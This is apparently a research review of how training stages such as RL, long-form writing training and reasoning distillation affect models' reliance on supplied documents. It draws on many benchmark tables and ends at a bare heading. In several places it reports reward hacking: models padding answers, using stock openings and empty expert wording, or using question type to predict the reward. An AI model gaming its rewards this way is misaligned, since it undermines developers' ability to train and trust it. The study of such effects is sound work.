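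The pairing was essential. In another run, the answerable training examples were all single-fact questions and the unanswerable ones all needed several facts. The reward was still correct for every example, but the model could use the type of question to predict whether to answer. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 95.6% of the multi-fact questions that its document did answer, and answered 83.2% of the single-fact questions that its document didn't. Swapping the two types reversed the pattern. A reward that checks the source therefore teaches a model to check it only if no easier clue predicts the reward.

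### Rewards for long documents

Ramos and colleagues rewarded answers about long inputs without needing a judge to read 100,000 tokens. They had a large model write questions and reference answers from books, web pages, scientific papers and code, and discarded questions that a short extract could answer. During reinforcement learning, a small model, Qwen3-4B, compared each new answer only with the reference answer and gave a reward of 0 or 1. It agreed with human annotators on 84.8% of 250 examples. Because the judge doesn't see the document, mistakes in the reference answers can make the reward wrong.

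They gave Qwen3-1.7B supervised training on this material before the reinforcement learning. During the reinforcement learning, they replaced the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model with a penalty for differing from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. About a tenth of the training text was short examples, to preserve the model's skills on short inputs.

On RULER, a set of needle tests and related tasks, the average score rose from 64.5 to 74.8, and the score at 128,000 tokens rose from 11.0 to 44.5. Scores also rose on tests that need more than retrieval, such as questions about several documents (from 23.4 to 43.1). Average performance on short inputs held steady.

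The reward accounts for only part of the improvement. Supervised training alone had already improved performance on long inputs, the stronger model supplied guidance on every token, and the team was extending the model to 128,000 tokens at the same time. Reinforcement learning improved performance further, but the same reinforcement learning without the supervised stage led to a worse balance between performance on short and long inputs.

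### What follows for reinforcement learning

These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning does not in itself weaken a model's use of documents. It improved context reliance, abstention or the reading of long texts when the reward depended on the source and the model's own answers varied enough to receive different rewards. When the reward had no access to the source, accuracy on stories stayed near chance. The calculation with the two licences suggests that such a reward can also worsen the model's use of unusual documents, but none of these studies measured that directly in a standard RLHF run.

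Almost all the successful rewards came from programs or AI judges with an answer key. The clearest case of human raters checking the source is still the summarisation experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, in which GPT-2 became far more accurate, mostly by copying. Raters can compare a summary with a news article in a minute or two, but checking a claim against a 60-page licence takes much longer. A rater who skips that check gives much the same signal as a reward model that never received the licence.

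## Does training a model to write long texts weaken its reading of long ones?

In the most direct test of how long-form training affects reading, supervised training on long answers slightly lowered two models' scores on questions about long documents. Reinforcement learning for writing then raised the scores above their original levels.

### How developers teach a model to write at length

In 2024, chat models could take inputs of 100,000 tokens but rarely wrote more than about 2,000 words, even when users asked for 10,000. In *LongWriter* (2024), Bai, Zhang and colleagues traced this limit to supervised fine-tuning. They trained GLM-4-9B, an open model, on three versions of the same data, with answers no longer than 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words. The resulting models wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively.

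The team then had GPT-4o write longer examples in stages. It planned each paragraph and its word count, then wrote the paragraphs one at a time, with everything written so far in its prompt. The team mixed the resulting 6,000 long answers with 180,000 ordinary chat examples to train GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The long answers made up only 3% of the examples but influenced training much more than that share suggests. The team averaged the loss over all the answer tokens in a batch, because averaging within each answer before averaging across answers gave each word of a long answer too little weight and led to worse long texts. If the long answers averaged 5,000 words and the ordinary ones 350 (invented numbers), the long ones would supply nearly a third of the words counted in the loss.

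The GLM model also had a round of DPO, on about 50,000 ordinary preference pairs and 4,000 pairs for long writing. For each long-writing request, the model wrote four answers. The answer with the best combined score for quality and length became the preferred one, and a random pick from the other three became the rejected one. If the user asks for $l$ words and the model writes $l'$, the length score is

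$$S_l=\begin{cases}100\cdot\max\!\big(0,\,1-\tfrac{1}{3}(l'/l-1)\big) & \text{if } l'>l\\[4pt]100\cdot\max\!\big(0,\,1-\tfrac{1}{2}(l/l'-1)\big) & \text{if } l'\le l\end{cases}$$

When a prompt asks for 3,000 words, a 6,000-word answer gets a length score of 67 and a 1,500-word answer gets 50. DPO raised the model's average length score from 78.6 to 82.6 and its quality score, which GPT-4o assigned, from 82.3 to 85.4.

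Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, used reinforcement learning instead of supervised examples. They started from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, continued its pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, and then ran 150 steps of GRPO with three rewards:

- a length reward, for staying within a word range that another model had predicted for the request
- a writing reward, from a reward model fitted to preferences that people had labelled
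- a format reward, for putting the reasoning before the answer and avoiding repetition

The three rewards had equal weight, so the writing reward, which is human feedback in the strict sense, supplied only a third of the signal. It covers qualities such as fluency, coherence and helpfulness, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover detailed factual accuracy. They set $\beta$ to zero, which removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The model sometimes exploited the rewards with stock openings such as "Early morning", slightly altered repetitions and expert-sounding words that added nothing.

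The main experiments in LongWriter and LongWriter-Zero don't test how well the models read. The requests in LongWriter's benchmark average only 88 words. Some requests in LongWriter-Zero's benchmarks include source material, but the scores measure overall writing quality, so they don't isolate misread sources or errors late in a long answer.

### Reading scores before and after writing training

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) did test reading in *Writing-RL*. They started with the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so their results show the effect of adding writing training to a finished chat model. They first used supervised training on long-form writing examples, then reinforcement learning with PPO on about 1,500 selected requests from each of two writing datasets.

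During reinforcement learning, an AI judge compared each text with a reference that a language model had written. The model being trained scored 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. After a win, the next comparison for that request used a stronger reference. No people rated the texts, so this isn't evidence about human feedback. The prompts averaged under 1,000 tokens, while the answers could be up to 10,000 tokens long.

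The reading test was LongBench v2, which has 503 multiple-choice questions about long texts. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. Its short texts run to 32,000 words, its medium ones to 128,000 and its long ones to about two million. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | All | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat version | 29.6 | 38.9 | 26.0 | 21.3 |
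| after supervised writing training | 27.6 | 35.0 | 25.1 | 20.4 |
| after further reinforcement learning | 31.8 | 42.1 | 25.7 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat version | 30.2 | 35.6 | 27.4 | 26.9 |
| after supervised writing training | 28.4 | 36.7 | 23.7 | 24.1 |
| after further reinforcement learning | 32.8 | 42.2 | 29.3 | 24.1 |

Supervised training lowered the overall scores by about 2 points, or roughly ten questions, and reinforcement learning raised them by about 4 points. All of these changes are close to sampling error.

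Llama's score on the longest texts fell from 26.9 to 24.1 and stayed there after reinforcement learning, so the later gain didn't extend to every length. But that fall is only three questions, and every score in the last column is close to what guessing would give. Lei and colleagues put the models' context limit at about 32,000 tokens, which is too short to fit any of the medium or long texts in full, so scores on those texts can't show much about how well the models read a whole text.

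The short texts are therefore the fairest test. On these, supervised training lowered Qwen's score by 3.9 points but raised Llama's by 1.1, while reinforcement learning brought both to about 42. The gain from reinforcement learning is more consistent. It also appeared in four other versions of Qwen's training, which used a different judge, a different kind of reward or a different order of references. Their overall scores ranged from 31.0 to 32.2. These runs all used the same questions, so they don't remove the sampling error, but they make it less likely that the gain came from a lucky training run.

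In another run, Lei and colleagues gave Qwen supervised training on the data they had used for reinforcement learning. It scored 29.4, almost the same as the original chat model, so even the fall after supervised training may depend on the training examples.

### A loss of reading or general forgetting?

Supervised writing training also lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and no documents to read. Qwen fell from 71.9 to 69.7 and Llama from 66.0 to 65.0. These drops are about as large as those on LongBench v2 and less likely to be due to chance, because MMLU has many more questions. They suggest that the training slightly weakened the models' abilities in general, with no special loss in reading.

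Reinforcement learning left the MMLU scores almost unchanged, at 69.8 and 65.0. Lei and colleagues conclude that their method preserves general abilities, but they compare the final models with the supervised ones, which leaves out the earlier fall in scores. The models probably did not improve on LongBench v2 by recovering what they had forgotten, because that should have raised their MMLU scores too.

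### Does writing well require reading well?

Lei and colleagues explain the gain by arguing that writing a good long text requires a thorough understanding of everything written so far. If so, reinforcement learning for writing would train a model to keep track of a long text, whether the model or the user wrote it. LongWriter provides some support for this, since the coherence of GPT-4o's long texts fell by 6% when it wrote the paragraphs without the earlier ones in its prompt.

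The scores after supervised training are hard to reconcile with this explanation. That stage produced most of the improvement in writing, raising Qwen's average on three writing benchmarks from 69.9 to 82.2 and Llama's from 65.4 to 84.0, yet reading scores fell. Reinforcement learning added only 2 or 3 more points on writing, and reading scores rose. Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to the training method. They argue that supervised training makes a model imitate examples, whereas reinforcement learning rewards results and so improves the underlying skill. They may be right, but their account implies that better writing alone doesn't improve reading.

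The models may instead have become better at working through a multiple-choice question. Llama's answers on LongBench v2 became more than four times as long after supervised training, and another 13% longer after reinforcement learning. Length alone can't explain the gain, since the supervised model wrote nearly as much and scored lower. But the final model may have reasoned better in an answer of similar length, for example by checking its choice against the other options.

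The paper's example fits this alternative better than it fits the authors' account. The question asks for the order of four events in a long text, including a character's makeover at a salon. The supervised model failed to find the makeover and chose the wrong order. The final model chose the right order after reconsidering the options, but it had missed the same passage, since it wrote in its reasoning that the salon scene isn't in the text.

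One could separate reading from reasoning by asking all three versions to copy out the relevant passage before they answer. If reinforcement learning improved reading, the final model should find the right passage more often.

A newer study also found that the model that writes best isn't necessarily the one that reads best. In *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent the writing process behind 1.8 million scientific papers. Each training text contained a writing request, a plan and notes before each section, with the sections copied word for word from the paper. The team continued pretraining Qwen2.5-7B on 30 billion tokens of this material and 20 billion tokens of web text. They made three versions, each with notes from a different model (4, 9 or 27 billion parameters), and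 a fourth with the same papers but no notes.

The scores in the next table are out of 100. The writing score is an average over four benchmarks. Qasper and QASA contain questions about research papers, and the last two columns cover LongBench v2 texts, each with a different maximum length.

| Continued pretraining | Writing | Qasper | QASA | LongBench v2, up to 32k | LongBench v2, up to 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
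| None | 51.9 | 39.8 | 23.5 | 37.9 | 37.0 |
| Papers without notes | 52.1 | 35.9 | 24.3 | 43.1 | 38.0 |
| Notes by the 4B model | 54.3 | 38.5 | 25.4 | 37.9 | 35.9 |
| Notes by the 9B model | 53.5 | 40.0 | 24.5 | 40.5 | 39.1 |
| Notes by the 27B model | 53.6 | 43.0 | 24.7 | 44.0 | 40.2 |

Notes from the smallest model produced the best writing but the lowest scores of the three on two reading tests, Qasper and LongBench v2. Notes from the largest model produced the highest scores on those tests. Xu and colleagues warn that the reading tests are small, and the writing scores of the three versions differ by less than a point.

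These results suggest that a model can be trained to produce whole papers without losing much of its reading ability, at least when general text makes up two-fifths of the data. They don't show how supervised training on writing examples affects reading, because each version had that training before the writing tests but general instruction tuning before the reading tests.

The study also tested LongWriter-8B, the Llama version of LongWriter, on academic writing tasks, about half of which supplied a paper or an excerpt. LongWriter-8B scored 56.5, and the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.1. The two models come from different families, and the score combines tasks with and without documents, so the gap may have nothing to do with long-form training.

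### Short prompts and long answers

Writing data could also weaken reading because its prompts are much shorter than its answers, so the model gets hardly any practice at finding evidence in a long document. Writing-RL and the two LongWriter papers don't test this mechanism.

There is better evidence about the reverse imbalance, a long prompt with a short answer. In *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023) built Llama 2 Long, a version of Llama 2 for longer inputs. To create training examples cheaply, they used Llama 2's chat version to write questions and answers about passages from long documents, then put the whole document in the prompt. With a document of 16,000 tokens and an answer of 50, a loss on the answer alone would cover only 0.3% of the tokens. The team therefore tried adding a loss on the document, which trained the model to predict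 the document's text as well as the answer.

QuALITY and NarrativeQA test how well a model reads stories, and QMSum tests how well it summarizes meetings. Each test has its own scoring method, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Instruction-tuning data for Llama 2 Long | QuALITY | Qasper | NarrativeQA | QMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short examples only | 71.4 | 22.3 | 13.2 | 16.9 |
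| Short examples and pretraining text | 76.2 | 23.7 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Short and long examples, loss on the answer only | 59.3 | 35.7 | 22.3 | 13.4 |
| Short and long examples, loss on the document too | 77.3 | 38.9 | 23.3 | 18.5 |

When the loss was computed only on the answer, the long examples helped on Qasper and NarrativeQA but lowered the QuALITY score by 12 points, even though they were examples of answering from documents. Computing the loss on the document as well raised QuALITY from 59.3 to 77.3 and improved the other scores. Xiong and colleagues say the added loss makes learning more stable when inputs and outputs differ greatly in length.

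The same remedy, including the prompt in the loss, would do little for writing data, where prompts are short and answers are long. With a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 5,000, it would add only 2% to the tokens covered. Ordinary pretraining text is a more promising option. In the second row of the table, it raised the QuALITY score by almost 5 points without any long questions. OpenAI had protected InstructGPT's reading scores in much the same way. Including the document in the loss may have helped for the same reason, by continuing to train the model on long, ordinary text.

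A loss on the input doesn't always help, and it lowered Llama 3.1's scores in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*. The passages there were short enough that the model could already handle them. Llama 2 Long had only recently learned to handle long inputs, so it had more to gain from further training on them.

The length of the prompts used in tuning may also affect whether a model answers from the text it is given or from what it learned earlier. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Long Helps Short*, tuned a long-input version of Llama-3-8B either on short conversations or on questions about long texts. They then told each model that Shijiazhuang, a city in China, was a new city in the USA, and asked whether it was in China. The model tuned on short conversations gave the real-world answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 50% for the model tuned on long texts. Mixing the two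 kinds of data gave results in between.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that training on long inputs makes a model rely more on the text, while training on short ones makes it rely more on its parametric knowledge. However, guessing would also score 50% on a yes-or-no question. The two datasets also differ in more than length, since questions about a document depend on the prompt more than ordinary conversation does. If short prompts are the cause, long-form training with short prompts would probably reduce reliance on context too. But the experiment varied input length, so it can't show whether long answers strengthen or weaken the effect.

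### Models that write out long reasoning

Reasoning models also learn to produce long texts, but theirs are about the question in the prompt. DeepSeek made several by training smaller open models to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model, a process known as distillation. Wang, Li and Zeng (2025), in *Beyond Isolated Capabilities*, tested four of these on the task from *Lost in the Middle*, in which only one of many documents contains the answer, with between 10 and 80 documents in each prompt. They also asked the questions without any documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after distillation:

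| Model | No documents | 10 documents | 80 documents | Average with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 → 22.6 | 54.9 → 62.9 | 47.1 → 49.3 | 51.2 → 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38.2 → 30.7 | 68.1 → 70.5 | 48.2 → 61.4 | 57.1 → 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 40.2 → 40.7 | 73.6 → 73.4 | 55.5 → 65.0 | 63.9 → 68.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.4 → 56.1 | 83.4 → 83.4 | 71.5 → 76.3 | 77.0 → 79.8 |

All four models improved on average when they had documents, but three of them got worse without any, so better recall can't explain the gains. The three larger models gained most from distillation when there were many documents, and all four became less sensitive to where the answer appeared. In the researchers' example, the model goes through the documents one by one, compares their details with the question and checks for contradictions before it answers.

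The comparison isn't entirely even, because the distilled models could write up to 4,096 tokens while the originals answered directly. When Wang and colleagues asked the originals to reason step by step, only the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved, by 2 points, and the smallest Llama model lost almost 19. So writing more is not enough without training in how to use the extra text. But three of the four originals were base models, so distillation may simply have taught them to answer questions in the expected form. The fourth, Llama 3.3 70B, was already a chat model and gained the least from distillation, 2.8 points.

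The questions also required only one fact from one document, so they don't show whether distillation helps a model combine evidence from several documents. The results may also not hold for much longer texts, since *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* found that recall collapsed after similar training. Learning to reason at length may help a model examine the passages it can find, without preserving its ability to find distant ones.

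## Are longer answers less faithful to their source?

A long answer is more likely than a short one to contain an unsupported claim. One possible reason is that every extra sentence is another chance to make an error. Another is that later sentences are more likely to contain errors than earlier ones. Only the second would suggest that the model follows the document less closely as it writes.

### More sentences, more chances

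If a share $q$ of a model's sentences is unsupported, and errors occur independently, an answer of $n$ sentences contains at least one error with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each sentence independently has a 2% chance of containing an error ($q$ = 2%), an answer of 5 sentences has a 10% chance of at least one error and an answer of 50 sentences has a 64% chance. If errors cluster in a few bad answers, this chance rises more slowly with length.

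Longer answers have more chances to include an unsupported claim, but this affects a benchmark's scores only if the benchmark gives each answer a single verdict. Reporting the share of unsupported sentences or words corrects for length. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) found that models produced more hallucinated words in languages with plenty of training text because their answers were longer, according to its abstract on the claim-checking site Lenz. The rate per word, however, seemed unrelated to how much text a language has online.

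### Where the errors fall in a long summary

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, tested whether the rate of hallucination rises as responses get longer. Four chat models summarised Wikipedia documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and Llama also summarised scientific papers and government reports. Each model wrote a short summary (target 100–200 words) and a long one (target about 30% of the document's length).

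To score a summary, the team had a model break each sentence into single facts. HHEM, a small model trained to detect unsupported claims, then scored each fact against each part of the document, and the team kept the highest score for each fact. They divided every summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each. The next table averages the Wikipedia results over all eight document lengths, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the score for the first four parts of the summary, followed by the score for the last part.

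| Model | Short summaries | Long summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 → 0.71 | 0.74 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.78 → 0.73 | 0.78 → 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.81 → 0.76 | 0.83 → 0.82 |

The end of a summary was usually the part least supported by its source. Only Llama and Qwen fit Yang and colleagues' claim that this problem gets worse in long summaries. GPT-4o mini's drop in support was slightly larger in short summaries, and Mistral's almost disappeared in long ones.

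How close text is to the end of a summary seems to matter more than how many words come before it. For documents of 7,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini's short summaries averaged 172 words and scored 0.68 in their last fifth, which begins after about 140 words. Its long summaries averaged 925 words and scored 0.73 in their first fifth, which covers about 185 words.

One possible reason is that summaries often end with a general remark about what the document means. The prompt specified an "engaging" summary in a journalistic tone, which may have encouraged such endings. HHEM would also give a low score to a closing sentence that correctly combines several parts of the document, because it checks each fact against one part at a time.

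The team tried to rule out this kind of explanation by scoring human-written summaries of news articles. Their scores dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, while the scores of Llama's summaries of similar articles fell below 0.6. But the human summaries in that dataset are lists of highlights, which don't need a closing remark, so the comparison doesn't rule out that explanation.

A second measure gives little sign that long summaries are less faithful overall. When GPT-4 checked Llama's long summaries sentence by sentence, they scored 83.3% for faithfulness on the shortest documents and 86.8% on the longest, with no clear trend in between. The summaries of the longest documents were several times as long as those of the shortest, so they would still be more likely to contain at least one error.

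### Attention to the model's own text

Yang and colleagues suspect that as a model writes, it attends more to its own earlier sentences and less to the document. They divided the document and summary into blocks of 100 tokens and measured the attention between each block and the summary's first, middle and last sentences. In Llama, they report nearly four times as much attention for the last sentence as for the other two. Mistral was the exception, with similar amounts for all three. In most of the models, attention became more concentrated on the summary as it grew.

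Attention weights show which earlier tokens a model draws on at each step, but not what information it takes from them, whether later layers use that information, or what the model would have written with different weights. Some of the shift in attention toward the summary is also unavoidable, because the first sentence has no earlier summary text to attend to. Attending to the summary doesn't mean neglecting the document. The summary's earlier sentences contain information from the document, and the model has to attend to them to avoid repeating itself.

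The link with errors is a correlation, and Llama and Mistral differ in many other ways. A better test would redirect the model's attention to the document while it writes the last few sentences, much as the UCLA team steered attention in its needle tests, and check whether those sentences improve.

One of the remedies that Yang and colleagues tried was AdaCAD, which changes how a model chooses each word so that the context has more influence. With 7,000-token documents, it raised Llama's average over the first four parts from 0.74 to 0.80 but left the last part at 0.64. If the endings were weak because the document had too little influence, AdaCAD should have improved them too.

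Summarising the document in pieces and then merging the results worked better, scoring 0.75 in the last part. LongWriter's version of Llama scored 0.70 there, so its long-form training evidently didn't make the endings worse.

### Moving the errors without changing the length

Models that describe images also make more errors late in their answers. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested whether length itself causes these errors. They had three such models describe 500 photos and recorded how far into each description, as a fraction of its length, the model named an object that wasn't in the photo.

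The team then cropped each photograph to a central square with about a third of the original area. In a separate experiment, they added two sentences about the image to the prompt and asked for further details. The invented objects appeared earlier in both cases, and each additional sentence of description moved them earlier still. If errors depended only on the number of words already written, neither change should have made a difference.

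Zheng and colleagues argue that a model first describes what it can recognise, then starts to guess if it runs out of material before the answer is complete. It starts guessing earlier when the image is cropped or the prompt has already covered the obvious objects. The models also tended to invent the same objects across answers about an image. When the team used five different prompts for each image, only about 30% of the invented objects appeared in just one answer, which would be surprising if errors were random slips that built up with length.

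These were small models from 2023, and they were given images rather than documents. The same thing could happen with text, for example if a user asks for 2,000 words on a licence that supports only 500. Yang and colleagues can't test this, because their target length grew with the document. A better test would keep the target length fixed and vary the amount of source material. If running out of material causes the errors, they should start earlier with shorter documents.

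### Why feedback training makes answers longer

Training can increase a model's exposure to error by teaching it to write more. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on length in an early 7-billion-parameter Llama model, trained with PPO in three settings. The first used human comparisons of answers to general questions, which are human feedback in the strict sense. The second used upvotes on technical answers, and the third used preferences generated by a language model.

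With human comparisons, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into bands of similar length and compared those from before and after training. Only 2% of the reward gain remained within these bands. The remaining share was 27% with the generated preferences and 53% with the upvotes, where answers had little room to grow because they were already close to the length limit.

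They then replaced the reward model with a formula that considers only length:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\operatorname{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

Here $L$ is a target length, set at 156 tokens for the general questions. An answer of 156 tokens gets a reward of 1 and an answer of 78 tokens gets 0.5, whatever they contain. AI judges preferred the model trained with this reward to the supervised model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the learned reward. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may also have favoured longer answers.

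The reward model's preference for length was hard to remove. Its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length. When the team balanced the human comparisons so that longer answers did not win more often, the correlation fell to −0.13, but the model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

Newer papers still report problems with length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common way for models to earn undeserved reward. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescales the reward to discourage padding kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, so such training doesn't necessarily make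 answers longer.

DPO has a similar weakness because it sums log-probabilities over all the tokens in an answer. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), this encourages long answers when the preferred ones in the data are usually longer. The paper mentions a variant called SimPO, which uses the average log-probability per token instead.

Long answers can also come from the training algorithm rather than from raters' preferences. *CAPE* (2025) cites a flaw in GRPO, which divides an answer's penalty by its length. A penalty of 1 comes to 0.01 per token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens but only 0.001 in one of 1,000, so training does less to discourage long wrong answers.

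Some developers have now overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length biases in every reward model it tested, but several recent ones penalised long answers and could prefer a short wrong answer to a correct one. A model trained with one of these reward models might well write less than before.

### Worse grounding with the same reading

Suppose a model writes 10 sentences about a document before feedback training and 23 afterwards, the same proportional increase as in the experiment with human comparisons. If 2% of its sentences are unsupported both times, the share of answers with at least one error rises from 18% to 37%. A benchmark that grades each answer as a whole would show grounding getting much worse, although the error rate per sentence hasn't changed.

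The rate of unsupported claims per sentence can also rise even when the model uses its source as well as before. A longer answer about a licence can include additions that raters may like but the licence doesn't support, such as advice to consult a lawyer. To find out whether the model's use of the source has changed, one would have to check the claims that both versions make about the source, or compare answers of the same length.

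This is one way grounding scores could fall, but Singhal and colleagues didn't test it. They didn't compare answers with a supplied document in any of their three settings.

### Do reasoning models add more unsupported claims?

Reasoning models provide a test of this idea, because some of them seem to add a lot to the texts they summarise. Vectara, which makes HHEM, also runs a public leaderboard on which models are asked to summarise short articles using only the information in them. In *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, Vectara reported that HHEM found unsupported content in 14.3% of R1's summaries, compared with 3.9% for V3, the ordinary chat model that preceded it. A follow-up post, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, listed three more pairs of models. The last column gives the range of results when pairs of large language models judged the summaries instead of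 HHEM.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | HHEM | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3.9% → 14.3% | 2.0–3.0% → 3.1–4.4% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 1.5% → 2.4% | 1.4–1.9% → 0.9–1.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → its thinking version | 1.3% → 1.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 3.0% → 16.1% | – |

HHEM rated the reasoning model worse in every pair, but the AI judges rated o1 better than GPT-4o. Vectara then put R1's written reasoning in V3's prompt and had V3 write the summary. V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, to 3.3%, so R1's reasoning wasn't misleading. The extra claims seem to arise when R1 writes the final summary.

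Five people checked 50 articles for which HHEM had accepted one model's summary and rejected the other's. They found unsupported content in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. But 33 of R1's cases were "benign", meaning that the added information was true or reasonable. For example, R1 described *Weekly Idol* as a South Korean show, which the article didn't mention. Excluding benign cases leaves 13 summaries for R1 and 12 for V3. This suggests that R1 mostly added background knowledge, which Vectara calls "overhelping", and didn't misread articles more often than V3. The sample isn't representative, though, because it includes only articles on which HHEM's verdicts differed.

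R1 still broke the instruction to use only the article, and that can matter. In another example, it wrote "cannabis" where the article said only "plants". The plants were cannabis, but a reader couldn't have known that from the article.

Other scoring methods rank reasoning models much higher. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at Vectara, found in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that HHEM's balanced accuracy averaged 65.8% on four sets of human-labelled summaries, where guessing would give 50%. Their alternative, FaithJudge, gives an AI judge several other summaries of the same article, with the errors that people marked in them. It reached 84% on the hardest set.

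By this method, the reasoning model o3-mini had an error rate of 12.5% and GPT-4o had 15.9%. These rates include other tasks. On summaries alone the gap was small, as o3-mini made 37 errors in 222 and GPT-4o made 44. The judge was o3-mini itself, but o3-mini also did better than the two other models tested when Gemini 2.0 Flash was the judge. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a rate of 9.8% for a later version of R1, well below GPT-4o's.

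Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the two methods treat benign additions. FaithJudge accepted 50 of 84 summaries whose only fault was benign additions, whereas HHEM catches many of them. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because o3-mini also did well under HHEM. Its hallucination rate was only 0.8% in an August 2025 copy of Vectara's older leaderboard, kept by the software index Ecosyste.ms.

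Vectara later introduced a harder leaderboard with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and R1 were all above 10%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had a rate of 3.3%. Rates were generally higher for longer articles. This may be partly because longer summaries have more chances to contain an error. The prompt allows summaries of up to a fifth of the article's length, and HHEM gives one verdict per summary.

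None of these comparisons isolates reasoning training, because the models in each pair also differ in other ways. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) instead varied how much a single model reasons, using 100 texts from each of eight datasets, including news, dialogue and scientific papers. GPT-5 produced the most faithful summaries by two automatic measures. Human raters also ranked it first of five systems for faithfulness (4.42 out of 5) but last for conciseness (3.17). A model can evidently write relatively long summaries and still be more faithful than its competitors.

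GPT-5's faithfulness fell on all three datasets tested as its reasoning setting rose from minimal to high. Yuan and Zhang attribute this to "over-thinking", in which the model fills gaps in the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't show the same steady decline. On scientific papers, one measure of its faithfulness rose from 0.88 without reasoning to 0.98 with up to 256 reasoning tokens, then fell to 0.75 with up to 1,024. The other measure was highest with the most reasoning.

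## How would an evaluation show that training weakened the use of context?

None of the experiments described so far rules out every other explanation for a lower score, but a single evaluation could combine their best features. It would put the same questions to versions of one model that differ by one stage of training. The hard part is keeping everything else constant, because a new prompt format, longer answers or a strict scoring rule can lower the score as much as a real loss of the ability to use context.

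### Which models to compare

An evaluation can compare the public checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 from one training stage to the next. Checkpoints saved within a stage are also useful, because a model's reliance on context can rise and then fall before instruction tuning ends.

A change in context use after one training stage doesn't show what caused it. To test whether training on long answers weakens the use of context, a developer could start two runs from the same checkpoint, one trained on long answers and the other on the same number of tokens in short answers. Two more runs with source documents in the prompts would show whether the lack of documents, rather than the length of the answers, caused the decline. To test human feedback, people and an AI model could label the same pairs of answers, and the developer could then run identical preference training on each set of labels. The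 developer couldn't make this comparison with the Tülu 3 or OLMo 3 data, because no people chose the preferred answers in it.

Released checkpoints also come from a single training run, which may have gone unusually well or badly. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) allowed for this by repeating each round of fine-tuning with three random seeds.

### Context gain

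The evaluator should ask each question twice, once with the text and once without it. Context gain is the difference in accuracy:

$$G=A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}$$

The next table uses invented scores to show three ways in which training could change a model.

| Checkpoint | With the text | Without the text | Context gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| After training, model A | 62 | 32 | 30 |
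| After training, model B | 62 | 40 | 22 |
| After training, model C | 70 | 48 | 22 |

Model A got worse both with and without the text. Model B got worse only with the text, as one would expect if its use of context had weakened. Model C has the same context gain as B, but only because it now knows more of the answers without the text. An evaluator should therefore report the scores with and without the text along with the gain. Questions that neither checkpoint can answer without the text are the most informative, because a lower score on them can't come from forgetting the answers.

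An increase in context gain can also be misleading. After distillation from DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 8B's context gain on questions about multiple documents rose from 20.0 to 32.8 points, but two-thirds of that rise came from worse answers without the documents.

*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) gives scores with and without the text for five chat models. GPT-4o scored 50.1% with the text and 33.1% without it, a context gain of 17.0 points. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models in the Writing-RL experiments, scored 30.0% and 25.8%, a gain of only 4.2 points. Guessing would give 25%, so the smaller model got very little out of these texts to begin with, and the test leaves little room to detect a loss after further training.

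### Texts that contradict the model or lack the answer

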